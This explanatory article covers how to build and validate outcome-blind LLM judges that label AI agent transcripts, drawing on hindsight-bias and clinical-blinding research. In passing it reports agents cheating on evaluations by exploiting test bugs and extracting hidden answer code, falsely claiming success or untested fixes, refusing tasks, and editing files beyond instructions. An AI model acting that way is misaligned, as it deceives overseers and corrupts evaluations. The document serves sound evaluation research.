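# Outcome-blind LLM judges for agent transcripts, and how to validate them against human annotation

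## Agent transcripts, outcome labels and LLM judges

An outcome-blind LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads the record of what an AI agent did on a task and labels the agent's behaviour without seeing the result. Researchers use these judges because agents produce more text than people have time to read, and because a score leaves out much of what matters about an agent, such as whether it tested its work or ignored an instruction. Judges make mistakes, so researchers also have people label a sample of the records and compare the two sets of labels. How much researchers can conclude from the judge's labels depends on how closely they match the human labels and on what information the judge received.

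### The run and its record

An agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a common version of the loop. The model receives a message about its role and then the task instruction. It replies with a message that can contain reasoning, commentary and a tool call. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the output as the next message. These two steps repeat until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit.

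A run is one attempt at one task. Its transcript records the instructions, the messages, any visible reasoning, the tool calls and the tool outputs. Here is an invented transcript from a coding agent asked to fix a small bug.

| Message | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Fix `parse_price` in `prices.py`. It crashes on prices with thousands separators, such as "1,250.00". |
| 2 | Reasoning, tool call | The comma probably breaks the conversion to a number. Opens `prices.py`. |
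| 3 | Tool output | `return float(text)` |
| 4 | Tool call | Changes the line to `return float(text.replace(",", "", 1))` |
| 5 | Tool output | File saved. |
| 6 | Reasoning, tool call | The example from the instruction should work now. Runs `parse_price("1,250.00")`. |
| 7 | Tool output | `1250.0` |
| 8 | Final reply | Fixed. Prices with thousands separators now work. |

Beside the transcript sits the metadata, meaning everything stored about the run that is not part of the run itself:

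```
task_id:        prices-03
agent:          demo-agent
model:          model-A
score:          0
success:        false
message_count:  8
total_time:     41
total_tokens:   3912
error:          none
```

The run failed. The hidden test used for scoring also included the input "1,250,000.00". The agent's edit deletes only the first comma, so the function crashed again.

The field names come from Meridian Labs' *Transcripts*, a documentation page for Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing agent records. Inspect Scout keeps the messages, the score and the success field in one object. Docent, a similar tool from the research organisation Transluce, keeps scores in the metadata by convention and lets a judge's instructions refer to metadata fields. With either tool, a researcher who wants to hide the result from a judge has to remove it deliberately.

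### Two labels for one run

The `success: false` entry is an outcome label, which records the result that a test or grader assigned to the run. A behaviour label records whether a defined behaviour occurs in the transcript, such as the agent testing its fix before submitting. The agent in the invented run did this in message 6, so the behaviour label is "yes" and the outcome label is "fail", and both are correct.

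Real agents can also pass their own checks but fail an independent test. Such cases prompted *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which examines 249 runs that failed an independent test. These runs can show how checks go wrong, but not whether checking helps, because there are no successful runs to compare them with.

Testing whether agents that check their own work succeed more often requires an outcome label and a behaviour label for each run. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks. They sorted every step into a category with fixed text-matching rules, then compared the share of steps each agent spent on validation with the share of tasks it solved. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation tended to solve more tasks (rank correlation +0.50), but one agent solved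 78% of the tasks with almost no validation.

That correlation is across agents, though, not across runs. The agents ran on different language models, and Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the model drives both how an agent behaves and how often it succeeds. A stronger model may check more and solve more without the checking causing the success. The choice of comparison can also reverse a result. In their data, each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but when agents were compared on the same task, those that succeeded took about 10% more steps on average than those that failed.

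Text-matching rules can be applied without anyone reading the transcripts, and for some behaviours they are enough. They are less reliable for detecting whether an agent checked its work. A rule that looks for the project's test command would miss message 6 in the invented run, where the agent called the function directly. It would also count an agent that ran the tests only once, before changing the code, to see the bug. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to follow what the agent was doing and when.

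Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, looked for refusals by searching the messages of agents on cybersecurity tasks for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but when they read the transcripts they saw that models worded refusals in many ways, and some clear refusals contained none of the keywords.

### When the behaviour label changes the result

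A researcher might still think of behaviour labels as colour, a supplement to the real result. Sometimes they decide the result.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports a "50% time horizon" for new models. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating when the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

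METR normally marks a cheating run as a failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gives about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives more than 270 hours. The estimate for the same model and runs therefore changes by a factor of more than twenty depending on how runs labelled as cheating are treated.

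METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Its post does not explain how it detected the cheating, so the figures are not evidence about LLM judges in particular. But they show how much a result can depend on a label that a person or model has to assign by examining what the agent did.

A failing score can also be misleading. In the AISI case study, one model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. These runs all count as failures, though they don't show whether the model could have done the task.

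### Why researchers hand the reading to a model

People are the best choice for reading a few dozen transcripts, but larger collections are hard to read by hand. UK AISI had 6,390 transcripts in that study, from nine models with ten attempts each at 71 tasks, and most were between 100 and 800 messages long. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Manual review at scale is possible but takes a major effort. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts and involved manual review of 2,690 runs, equal to only about a quarter of the size of the collection.

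An LLM judge is a language model that researchers use to label transcripts by telling it what to look for. It is also called an "autograder" or, in Inspect Scout, a "scanner", though a scanner can also be a plain keyword search.

Some researchers use the judge only as a filter. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) used a model to flag runs that might involve cheating on tasks with pass-or-fail scores. So many of the flags were false alarms that people then reviewed the flagged runs by hand. Other researchers use the judge's labels directly as data, without a person checking each one. This saves far more labour, but the judge has to be much more accurate.

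### What the judge reads

A judge applies a rubric, which is a written definition of the behaviour with decision rules, examples and the answer format. Under one possible rubric for the running question, the judge answers "yes" if the agent, after its last change to the code, runs something whose output could reveal that the change is wrong; rereading the file does not count. The people who label the same transcripts should apply the same rubric. Otherwise, they and the judge may disagree only because they were answering different questions.

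The researcher must also choose what to include in the judge's input besides the rubric. A judge is outcome-blind if it does not receive the outcome label. Researchers withhold it because a judge that receives it may base its behaviour labels partly on the outcome, which would create part of any link found between behaviour and success.

Many good transcript analyses give the judge the score. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a system in which LLM reviewers look for cheating, and it gives them the original score and information about the intended solution. This makes sense because the reviewers have to say whether the cheating led directly to a successful result. Dubois and colleagues also list the original scores as context that a researcher can add to a judge's prompt. Including the score is a problem only when someone uses labels from a judge that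 was given it to test whether the behaviour predicts the score.

A judge is outcome-blind if the researcher withholds the result from it, but it may still be able to work the result out. A judge that understands Python could notice that the edit in the invented run removes a single comma, and guess that the hidden test failed. Anything in the judge's input that gives the result away is an outcome leak. In the AISI study, transcript length was a clue to the result because an attempt ended as soon as the agent submitted the correct answer. Transcripts with fewer than 100 messages tended to be successes.

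An outcome-blind judge is different from an outcome-only judge, which reads only the agent's final reply, though people sometimes confuse the two. In the invented run, an outcome-only judge would see one line saying that prices with thousands separators now work. It could assess whether the reply is clear or responsive, but not whether the agent tested anything, because that evidence is in messages 6 and 7. An agent can also claim in its final reply to have run tests it never ran, and an outcome-only judge could not check that claim.

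### What one blind judge panel found

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, asked outcome-blind judges something very close to the running question. They collected 2,669 runs by ten agents on command-line tasks. Three LLM judges read each run with the task instruction but without the official score. The judges marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, then recorded whether it checked that solution afterwards and whether the check exposed an error. To determine whether the solution was correct, the researchers replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point in a fresh environment and ran the official test there.

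Agents checked their work in 99.53% of the runs that reached a complete solution, which leaves almost no unchecked runs to compare them with. All ten agents used the same surrounding software, and Luo and colleagues caution that the rate may depend on it. The runs differed in what the checks achieved. Checks caught 61.43% of the incorrect solutions, and agents repaired about half of the errors they caught. When a check found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time.

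Across the ten agents, the repair rate had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study counts a repair as successful when the final solution passes the official test. Agents with more passing solutions will therefore tend to score higher on both measures almost by construction. Hiding the score from the judges does not help if the outcome is part of the definition of the behaviour.

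### How to tell whether a judge is right

Researchers check a judge against human reference labels, the labels that annotators settle on for each transcript under the rubric. They do this on the validation sample, which is the set of human-labelled transcripts that nobody used to write or tune the judge's prompt.

Suppose the sample has 200 transcripts, and the annotators find that the agent checked its work in 120 of them and did not in 80. The judge flags 108 of the 120. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 90%. Of the 80 runs without a check it correctly leaves 60 unflagged, so its specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves alone, is 75%. Overall it agrees with the annotators on 168 of 200 transcripts, or 84%, and that single figure hides the fact that the judge is much worse at one half of the job. (Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects the agreement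 figure for chance.)

Sensitivity is hard to measure if people review only the transcripts the judge flagged. In 2025 METR compared its model-based monitor with a simpler method that looked for unusually high scores. Both found the same two cases of cheating, the monitor found two more, and the high-score method found one that the monitor had missed. The monitor therefore caught four of the five known cases, but the number of cases both methods missed is unknown.

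Specificity has the opposite problem when a behaviour is nearly universal. If 99.53% of agents check their work, a judge that always answers "yes" is right 99.53% of the time but has a specificity of zero. A small validation sample is unlikely to expose this flaw. Luo and colleagues compared their judges with human-reviewed labels on 20 transcripts. With 99.53% of agents checking their work, about nine in ten random samples of that size would contain only transcripts in which the agent did so.

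## Why a judge that knows the outcome produces a circular result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether agents that check their work succeed more often. She gives a judge each transcript along with its score, asks whether the agent checked its work, and finds that the judge answers "yes" more often for runs that passed. Checking may be associated with success, or the judge may have given successful agents the benefit of the doubt. She can't tell which from the labels, because the judge used the score to produce the labels she is now comparing with it.

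In the price-parsing run, for example, the agent tested its fix on a single example, which counts as a check under the rubric. A judge that knows the run failed might decide that one example was too little to count. If the hidden test had contained only that example, the run would have passed with the same eight messages, and the same judge might have accepted the check.

### What has to be true of the judge's errors

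Call the true behaviour B, the outcome Y and the judge's label J. The researcher wants to know how B relates to Y, but she observes only J and Y. A link between J and Y is evidence of a link between B and Y only if, given B, the judge's errors do not depend on Y:

```
P(J = yes | B, Y) = P(J = yes | B)
```

A judge's error is nondifferential if it flags the same share of passes as of failures, both among runs where the agent checked its work and among runs where it didn't and a flag is therefore wrong. If either rate differs between passes and failures, the error is differential, and the judge's label J can be linked to the outcome Y even when the agent's actual behavior B is not.

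A judge can be fairly inaccurate and still meet the condition. If the behaviour is truly present in a share p of a group of runs, then

```
share flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)
```

When sensitivity and specificity are the same for passes and failures, subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

```
gap in the labels = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap
```

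With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the multiplier is 0.7. The judge's errors shrink a true gap of 20 points to 14 points on average, which makes it harder to detect, but a true gap of zero stays at zero.

### A gap where none exists

In a hypothetical set of 500 passed runs and 500 failed runs, the agent checked its work in exactly 40% of each group, or 200 runs per group. The table compares a blind judge, which has the same error rates in both groups, with an informed judge, which sees the outcome and is more likely to answer "yes" when the run passed.

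| | Blind judge, passed runs | Blind judge, failed runs | Informed judge, passed runs | Informed judge, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Flagged, of 200 runs with a check | 160 | 160 | 180 | 140 |
| Flagged, of 300 runs without a check | 30 | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| Share of all 500 runs flagged | 38% | 38% | 48% | 31% |

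The blind judge understates the behaviour slightly, but by the same amount in both groups. The informed judge produces a 17-point gap between passed and failed runs, and the odds of a "yes" are about 2.05 times as high for passed runs. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 11 to 23 points, so the result would look reliable. Collecting more runs would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

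The problem would hardly show in the usual accuracy figures. Across all 1,000 runs, the informed judge has the same 80% sensitivity as the blind judge, and it labels 84.5% of runs correctly, compared with the blind judge's 86%. Its estimate of the behaviour's overall rate, 39.5%, is closer to the true rate than the blind judge's 38%. Someone who only wanted to know how often agents check their work could reasonably prefer the informed judge.

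An informed judge can also hide or reverse a real difference. If agents checked their work in 30% of passed runs and 50% of failed runs, the same informed judge would report checking in 41% of passed runs and 37.5% of failed runs.

These error rates are made up. Researchers can test whether the score affects a real LLM judge this much by giving the same judge the same transcripts with and without the score.

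### What outcome knowledge does to people

Psychologists have studied this problem in human judges for decades. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students a short description of a historical event or a clinical case and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the description, while others also read a final sentence naming one of the four as the true outcome. For most of the students who read it, that sentence was false.

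One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. In one group of students, those who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across his events and found this effect, called hindsight bias, in all 24. On average, students who had read an outcome rated it 10.8 percentage points more likely than students who had read no ending.

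The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they believed the British had won, and at 4.11 if they believed the Gurkas had won. Similarly, a judge might read the same test command in a transcript as diligence or as an afterthought, depending on how the run ended.

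Telling people to ignore the outcome did little to reduce its effect. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than in the first experiment. If LLM judges are anything like these students, adding "do not take the score into account" to the prompt is a poor substitute for leaving the score out.

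FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of this work and two failed ones. The successful replication, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment with the instruction to ignore the ending. One of the failed replications is from 2025.

Fischhoff's students can be partly defended. Learning who won a war may teach a reader something true about the two armies, and nobody knows the correct probability for a single historical event. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ruled out this defence by stating the odds. In one of their cases, a man with heart disease can have an operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. His physician goes ahead with the operation. Twenty undergraduates rated the quality of the thinking behind the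 decision on a scale from −3 to 3, and the average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Across 140 pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% and the failed version higher in 9.3%. The rest were ties, partly because many students remembered their answer to the other version. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but still showed the bias, as did all four students who said they had not taken outcomes into account.

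Another of their experiments shows outcome bias favouring the worse decision-maker. Participants read about a student who wins $20 for drawing a red card from either of two decks. One deck is half red, and the other has an unknown mix. The student draws from the unknown deck first and then switches to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, and makes less sense after a red card, so the student who loses makes a better decision than the student who wins. Of the 29 people who read that the student won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

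The Decision Lab's *Why do we judge decisions by results alone?*, a secondary source, reports that researchers have repeatedly replicated the effect, including with Baron and Hershey's original design.

### Circular diagnoses

Medical researchers call this circularity incorporation bias. They measure how well a test detects a disease by comparing its results with a reference diagnosis, which plays the role that human labels play for a judge. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) explain that a test will look more accurate than it is if its result feeds into the reference diagnosis. They count it as the same bias when the experts making the reference diagnosis are not blinded to the test result.

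Kohn and colleagues give the example of a study of a blood test for acute heart failure. Two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure without seeing the blood test results, but they did see each patient's chest X-ray. The study then reported that the best clinical predictor of heart failure was an enlarged heart on the X-ray. Kohn and colleagues point out that this shows only that the cardiologists gave the X-ray a lot of weight. A researcher makes the same mistake by showing a judge the score and then reporting that the judge's labels predict the score.

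The bias can arise even when nobody copies one result into the other. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a 2021 review, notes that a positive test may lead a reader to search the reference images more carefully for disease. A judge that knows a run failed could likewise search harder for the mistake. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 that a test may look better than it is unless researchers interpret it and establish the diagnosis independently of each other.

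The annotators also have to be blind to the score, because seeing it can bias their labels in the same direction as an informed judge's. Kohn and colleagues show that when a test and its reference standard make correlated errors among patients of the same true status, the test's sensitivity and specificity usually come out too high, whereas independent errors usually make both come out too low. An informed judge that shares its annotators' bias could therefore get better validation figures than a blind judge that is right more often.

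Diagnostic studies don't clearly show the effect that this logic predicts. In *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) analysed 487 studies and compared the diagnostic odds ratio, a summary measure of accuracy, between studies with and without various flaws. The ratio was 1.4 times as high in studies with incorporation (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.8) and 1.1 times as high in studies without full blinding (0.8 to 1.6). Neither result is distinguishable from no effect. But only 24 of the studies had incorporation, and 216 didn't report whether the readers were blind, so this is weak evidence for or against an effect.

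### Assessors who know the treatment

Clinical trials offer a closer test, because some have used both blinded and non-blinded assessors on the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the assessments called for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they divided the treatment's odds ratio for failure based on non-blinded assessments by the one based on blinded assessments. The combined result was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Assessors who knew which patients had received the new treatment exaggerated its benefit by 36% on average.

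The errors differed between the groups, just as the informed judge's errors do in the table. Compared with blinded assessors, non-blinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures among patients who received the new treatment but only 18% fewer among the controls. In the median trial, reclassifying only about 3% of the patients would have removed the bias. Blinded and non-blinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of assessments, so fairly high agreement did not prevent a badly distorted comparison between the groups.

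Later reviews find smaller effects, and some find none. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three reviews of trials with both kinds of assessor, covering 83 trials, and found a ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.81 to 0.92). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) reports a ratio of 1.01 for objective and subjective outcomes pooled. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for harms, and almost the same for subjective harms alone.

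Most of the null results come from comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, 2013) argues that this is less reliable than comparing two assessments of the same patients, because blinded trials may also be larger and better run in other ways. The same-patient evidence therefore deserves more weight, and it points to a real bias of uncertain size. In the 2012 review, the ratio was 0.55 for the most subjective assessments and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, though the trend was not statistically significant. If the pattern carries over to transcripts, a judge that knows the outcome is more likely to be biased when answering "did the agent check its work adequately?" than "did the agent run the test command?"

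### Model names, conditions and hypotheses

The assessors in these trials knew the treatment rather than a score, which was enough to bias the comparison between treatments. The same argument applies to any variable that a researcher will compare with the labels. If she wants to know whether model A checks its work more often than model B, the judge's errors must not depend on the model. A judge that sees the name of a well-regarded model may label its transcripts more generously, and the table above would then apply with "model A" and "model B" in place of "passed" and "failed".

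What a judge must not see therefore depends on the comparison being made. The cardiologists in the heart failure study saw the X-ray but not the blood test, so their diagnoses could be used to evaluate the blood test but not the X-ray. Similarly, a judge that sees the model name but not the score may be suitable for studying success within a single model but unsuitable for comparing models.

Experimental conditions are harder to hide. If a researcher adds "test your work before submitting" to half of the task instructions to see whether agents then test more, the condition becomes part of the transcript, and deleting the metadata won't remove it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues met the same problem in clinical trials. They excluded trials in which blinded assessors had clearly become unblinded, for example because ceramic material from the new treatment was visible on the X-rays. They also blinded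 team members who judged the quality of each trial, by first blanking out every comparison between the two kinds of assessor in their copies of the report. Researchers can redact transcripts in much the same way.

The judge doesn't need to know the researcher's hypothesis either. Judges can often guess whether an agent succeeded, so if the prompt mentions a suspicion that "successful agents check more", a judge may find more checking in the runs it thinks succeeded. If the judge couldn't tell which agents succeeded, the hint might not bias the comparison, because it could only shift the labels for all runs alike.

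### What blinding does not fix

Withholding the score removes only one source of differential error. The most obvious remaining source is an outcome leak in the transcript, such as a final tool output showing that all tests passed.

A blind judge can also make more errors on failed runs even if it doesn't infer that they failed. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. If a judge overlooks more in long transcripts, it will miss more of the agent's checks in failed runs, and agents will appear to check more often when they succeed. To detect this bias, researchers have to measure the judge's error rates separately for successful and failed runs.

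Even a perfect judge would not remove confounding by task difficulty. Suppose half of 1,000 runs are on easy tasks, which come with tests that the agent can run. Agents pass 80% of these runs and check their work in 60%. On the hard tasks, they pass 20% and check their work in 20%. Suppose that checking makes no difference to success within either kind of task. The 500 passed runs then include 260 with a check, or 52%, and the 500 failed runs include 140, or 28%. Every label is correct and the 24-point gap is real, but it exists because the easy tasks are easier both to pass and to check.

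According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021), no analytical technique can reliably correct a biased trial assessment afterwards. Transcript researchers have more options because a transcript doesn't change. They can run a new judge on it with the score hidden, or use human labels to estimate the judge's error rates in each group and adjust the comparison.

### When the judge needs the result

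Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision when the person judging it doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. For example, if all anyone knows is that a space shuttle exploded, it is reasonable to suspect that someone decided badly. A transcript leaves much less to infer because it contains the instructions and tool outputs that the agent received, although some of the agent's reasoning may be missing.

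A judge that uses the score might well label unclear transcripts more accurately than one that doesn't. For example, 100 runs might have damaged records that don't show whether the agent checked its work. A judge could label the successful runs as checked and the failed runs as unchecked, and it would be right more often than chance if successful agents do check more often. Those labels would be useful for describing individual runs. But a study that used them to test whether successful agents check more often would find that they do in these 100 runs, whether or not it is true.

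The objection is more serious for behaviours that are partly defined by the result, such as falsely claiming success. The agent in the price-parsing run did this, but a judge that can't see the result may not have the evidence to tell that the claim was false.

Researchers can often split a definition that depends on the outcome into two parts. To find false claims of success, for example, a blind judge labels whether the agent claimed success, and code then marks the claim as false if the run failed. Testing whether false claims predict failure would still be circular, because by definition they occur only in failed runs. But claims of success can occur in successful runs too, so the researcher can test whether agents make them less often when they have failed.

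Splitting also separates false claims from dishonest ones. The agent in the example had seen its fix work and had no sign of trouble. Whether it misled the user depends on what it knew when it wrote the reply, and the evidence for that is in the transcript. Like Fischhoff's students, a judge that knows the run failed may conclude that the agent should have seen the failure coming. The judge doesn't need the score to check whether an agent ran the tests it claims to have run either, because it can look for the tool call.

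The objection fully applies when the judge must decide whether a particular act caused a particular result. To decide whether ignoring a warning caused the failure, the judge needs to know which test failed and how. CAISI's reviewers likewise need the outcome when they decide whether cheating led to a successful result. For such questions, the researcher should give the judge the outcome and use the labels to describe what happened in those runs, but not as independent evidence that the behaviour is associated with success or failure.

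## Writing the rubric and preparing the transcript

To find out whether agents test their fixes before submitting, a researcher needs a rubric and a copy of each transcript that doesn't reveal the outcome. Dubois and colleagues at UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations divide building a judge into seven steps: define the purpose of the analysis, gather the transcripts in a database, read some of them, narrow the question, develop the judge, validate it, and use the results. These steps are meant for transcript analysis in general, including work where the judge may see the score, so a few need changing when researchers plan to compare the judge's labels with outcomes.

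### Narrowing the question

Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to start with a broad question and turn it into signals that someone could point to in a transcript. For example, "Why did the agent fail on a coding challenge?" might become "Are task failures due to missing tools?", and the signal would be an error such as "command not found".

A researcher might want to know whether agents are careful, but two people could read the same transcript and never agree on the answer. "Did the agent run the changed code after its last change and before submitting?" is much easier to settle, because the transcript records those events in order. An agent can run its code once and still be careless, so a researcher who asks this narrower question can only report on testing.

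The question also shouldn't depend on the result. For example, "Did the agent test its fix well enough?" depends on the result if people read "well enough" as "well enough to catch the bug".

### Message, step or run

A judge can label a single message, a step (one tool call and its output) or a whole run. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta et al., 2026) labels both steps and runs. In the agents it studies, one model proposes four or eight possible actions at every step and a second model picks one to carry out. Fixed rules label the actions. For example, an action gets the label "tests its last edit" if it runs code for the first time since the latest edit. An LLM judge labels whole runs, using 28 yes/no rubrics for bad behaviour such as skipping tests.

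The "tests its last edit" rule is nearly enough to answer the running question without a judge. But it counts any code execution as a test, even running a program that prints nothing whether or not the fix works.

Labels for whole runs have a different problem, which is that longer runs give a behaviour more chances to occur. If a behaviour has a 1% chance of occurring at each step, it will occur at least once in about half of 70-step runs but in only 29% of 34-step runs. Bhandari and colleagues found that the selector shortened the runs of one agent model, K2-Horizon, from about 70 steps on average to between 34 and 41. The share of its runs that the judge flagged for looping fell from 24% to 10% or less. At the level of single steps, however, the selector showed no statistically significant preference against repeating a command with this model. Shorter runs could therefore explain some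 of the drop, although the run-level and step-level labels define looping differently, and a good selector may also keep an agent out of situations where it would loop.

The running question mostly avoids this problem because each run has only one stretch between the last change and the end, but the judge still has to find that stretch. Dubois and colleagues decided against letting their refusal judge stop at the first refusal because a model can refuse at first and comply later. Similarly, a judge that stopped at the first test would count that test even if the agent changed something afterward.

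Researchers could also give the judge only the messages after the last change. This would save money and might help with long transcripts, since models tend to overlook details in the middle of long inputs. But the judge needs the change itself to determine whether a command ran the changed code.

### Reading transcripts first

Before writing the rubric, someone should read transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling transcripts of different lengths, from both passed and failed runs, and looking at oddities such as successes with suspiciously few steps. Reading turns up cases that are hard to anticipate, such as an agent that tests its fix and then edits a comment.

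In a blind study, a program can select both passed and failed runs for the person writing the rubric to read, without showing her the scores. If she sees the scores, she may notice what the failed runs have in common and write it into the rubric. The runs she reads should also stay out of the validation sample.

Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs from their database. That is sensible for many purposes, but it can distort a study of success if "incomplete" includes runs that hit a limit. In Bhandari and colleagues' baseline runs of Qwen3.6, a smaller agent model, 7.6% of attempts ended because of a context limit, a time limit or an error. All of those attempts counted as failures, so excluding them would have removed about one failure in seven and no successes.

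### A rubric for testing a fix

The rubric below is for coding tasks like the price-parsing example. The judge reads a transcript that ends with a marker in place of the agent's final reply.

```
RUBRIC: tested_fix, version 1

QUESTION
Did the agent test its fix before the end of the run?

DEFINITIONS
Fix: all changes the agent made to the project's code for this task.
Last change: the last message in which the agent altered that code.
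Test: a command that runs the changed code and prints something that
  could have shown the fix to be wrong.

Answer "yes" if the agent ran a test after the last change and the test's output appears before [END OF RUN]. Otherwise, answer "no" unless one of the other answers below applies.

THESE COUNT
- running the project's tests, if they reach the changed code
- calling the changed function directly on an example
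- running the whole program and printing its result

THESE DO NOT COUNT
- rereading the file or viewing a list of changes
- checking only that the code compiles or follows style rules
- running a test before the last change and not again
- writing a test without running it
- saying that the fix works or that the tests passed

BORDERLINE CASES
- The test used one easy example: yes. Do not grade thoroughness.
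- The test failed and the agent stopped anyway: yes.
- After the test, the agent changed only comments or
  documentation: yes.
- The test crashed before it reached the changed code: no.
- The test prints the same thing whether or not the code works: no.

OTHER ANSWERS
"no_fix": the agent never changed the project's code.
"cannot_tell": part of the record is missing, and the missing part
  could change the answer.

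TOUGH CALL
Set tough_call to true if the evidence is there but the rules above
support "yes" and "no" about equally well.

EVIDENCE
For "yes", copy the test command exactly and give its message number.
For "no", copy the last change and list every later command.
For "no_fix" or "cannot_tell", copy the passage that best shows why.

IGNORE
Whether the fix is correct and whether the agent completed the task.
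```

For the invented run, a correct answer would look like this:

```
{
  "explanation": "The last change is in message 4. In message 6 the
     agent called the changed function on the example from the
     instruction. A wrong fix could have crashed again.",
  "last_change": 4,
  "evidence": [{"message": 6, "quote": "parse_price(\"1,250.00\")"}],
  "answer": "yes",
  "tough_call": false
}
```

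Details like the line about comments can change a result. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) take real coding sessions, cut them partway through, and have one model play the user while another continues as the agent. In one scenario the user only asks questions, and a judge checks whether the agent edits files anyway. A human annotator agreed with the judge on seven of ten transcripts. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments, Markdown or a context document, which the annotator thought too minor to count.

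Lim and Neo kept the judge's answers because their rubric covered any file edit, with no exception for small ones. That is a fair reading. But after weighting the sample to match all the audits, they estimate that the annotator would have accepted only 55% of the judge's "yes" answers. A line in the rubric exempting small edits could therefore have cut the reported rate by almost half, although ten transcripts are far too few to trust the exact figure.

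The `no_fix` answer separates agents that skipped a test from agents that had nothing to test. Lim and Neo had a similar problem in a scenario where the agent might find and use a colleague's login credentials. In some runs, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credentials, so a "no" for those runs isn't evidence of restraint.

"Cannot tell" and "tough call" need different fixes, though people often treat them as the same. When an annotator cannot tell, evidence is missing, and the researcher can look for a fuller record. In a tough call, the evidence is there but the rules don't settle the case, so she needs a better rubric. Lim and Neo's annotator could answer "can't tell" and did so on two of ten transcripts about getting around a read-only file. Their judge didn't have that option, so it had to answer yes or no on the same two. The judge and the annotators should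 choose from the same set of answers. Researchers also shouldn't change "cannot tell" to "no" afterwards, because failed runs may be more likely to have missing records.

The judge has to copy a passage because, as Dubois and colleagues note, judges sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. A program can check whether the quoted words appear in the numbered message and reject the answer if they don't. This catches invented quotes, but it can't detect when the judge misreads a real one. It also works poorly for "no" answers because there is no passage to quote when a test wasn't run, so the rubric requires a list of the later commands instead. Dubois and colleagues also recommend having the judge write its explanation before its answer, which makes mistakes easier to spot.

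The rubric should contain everything that affects what counts as a test, so that the annotators see it too. The rest of the prompt should cover only the procedure. It should clearly mark where the transcript starts and ends and tell the judge to label the transcript, because Dubois and colleagues found that their judge sometimes continued the agent's task instead.

The last line of the rubric is an instruction to ignore success. Lim and Neo have a similar rule in a broader rubric for agents that exceed their instructions, where an unauthorised action gets the same score whether the agent did it well or badly. The instruction is easy to include, but Fischhoff's results with students are a reason not to rely on it alone.

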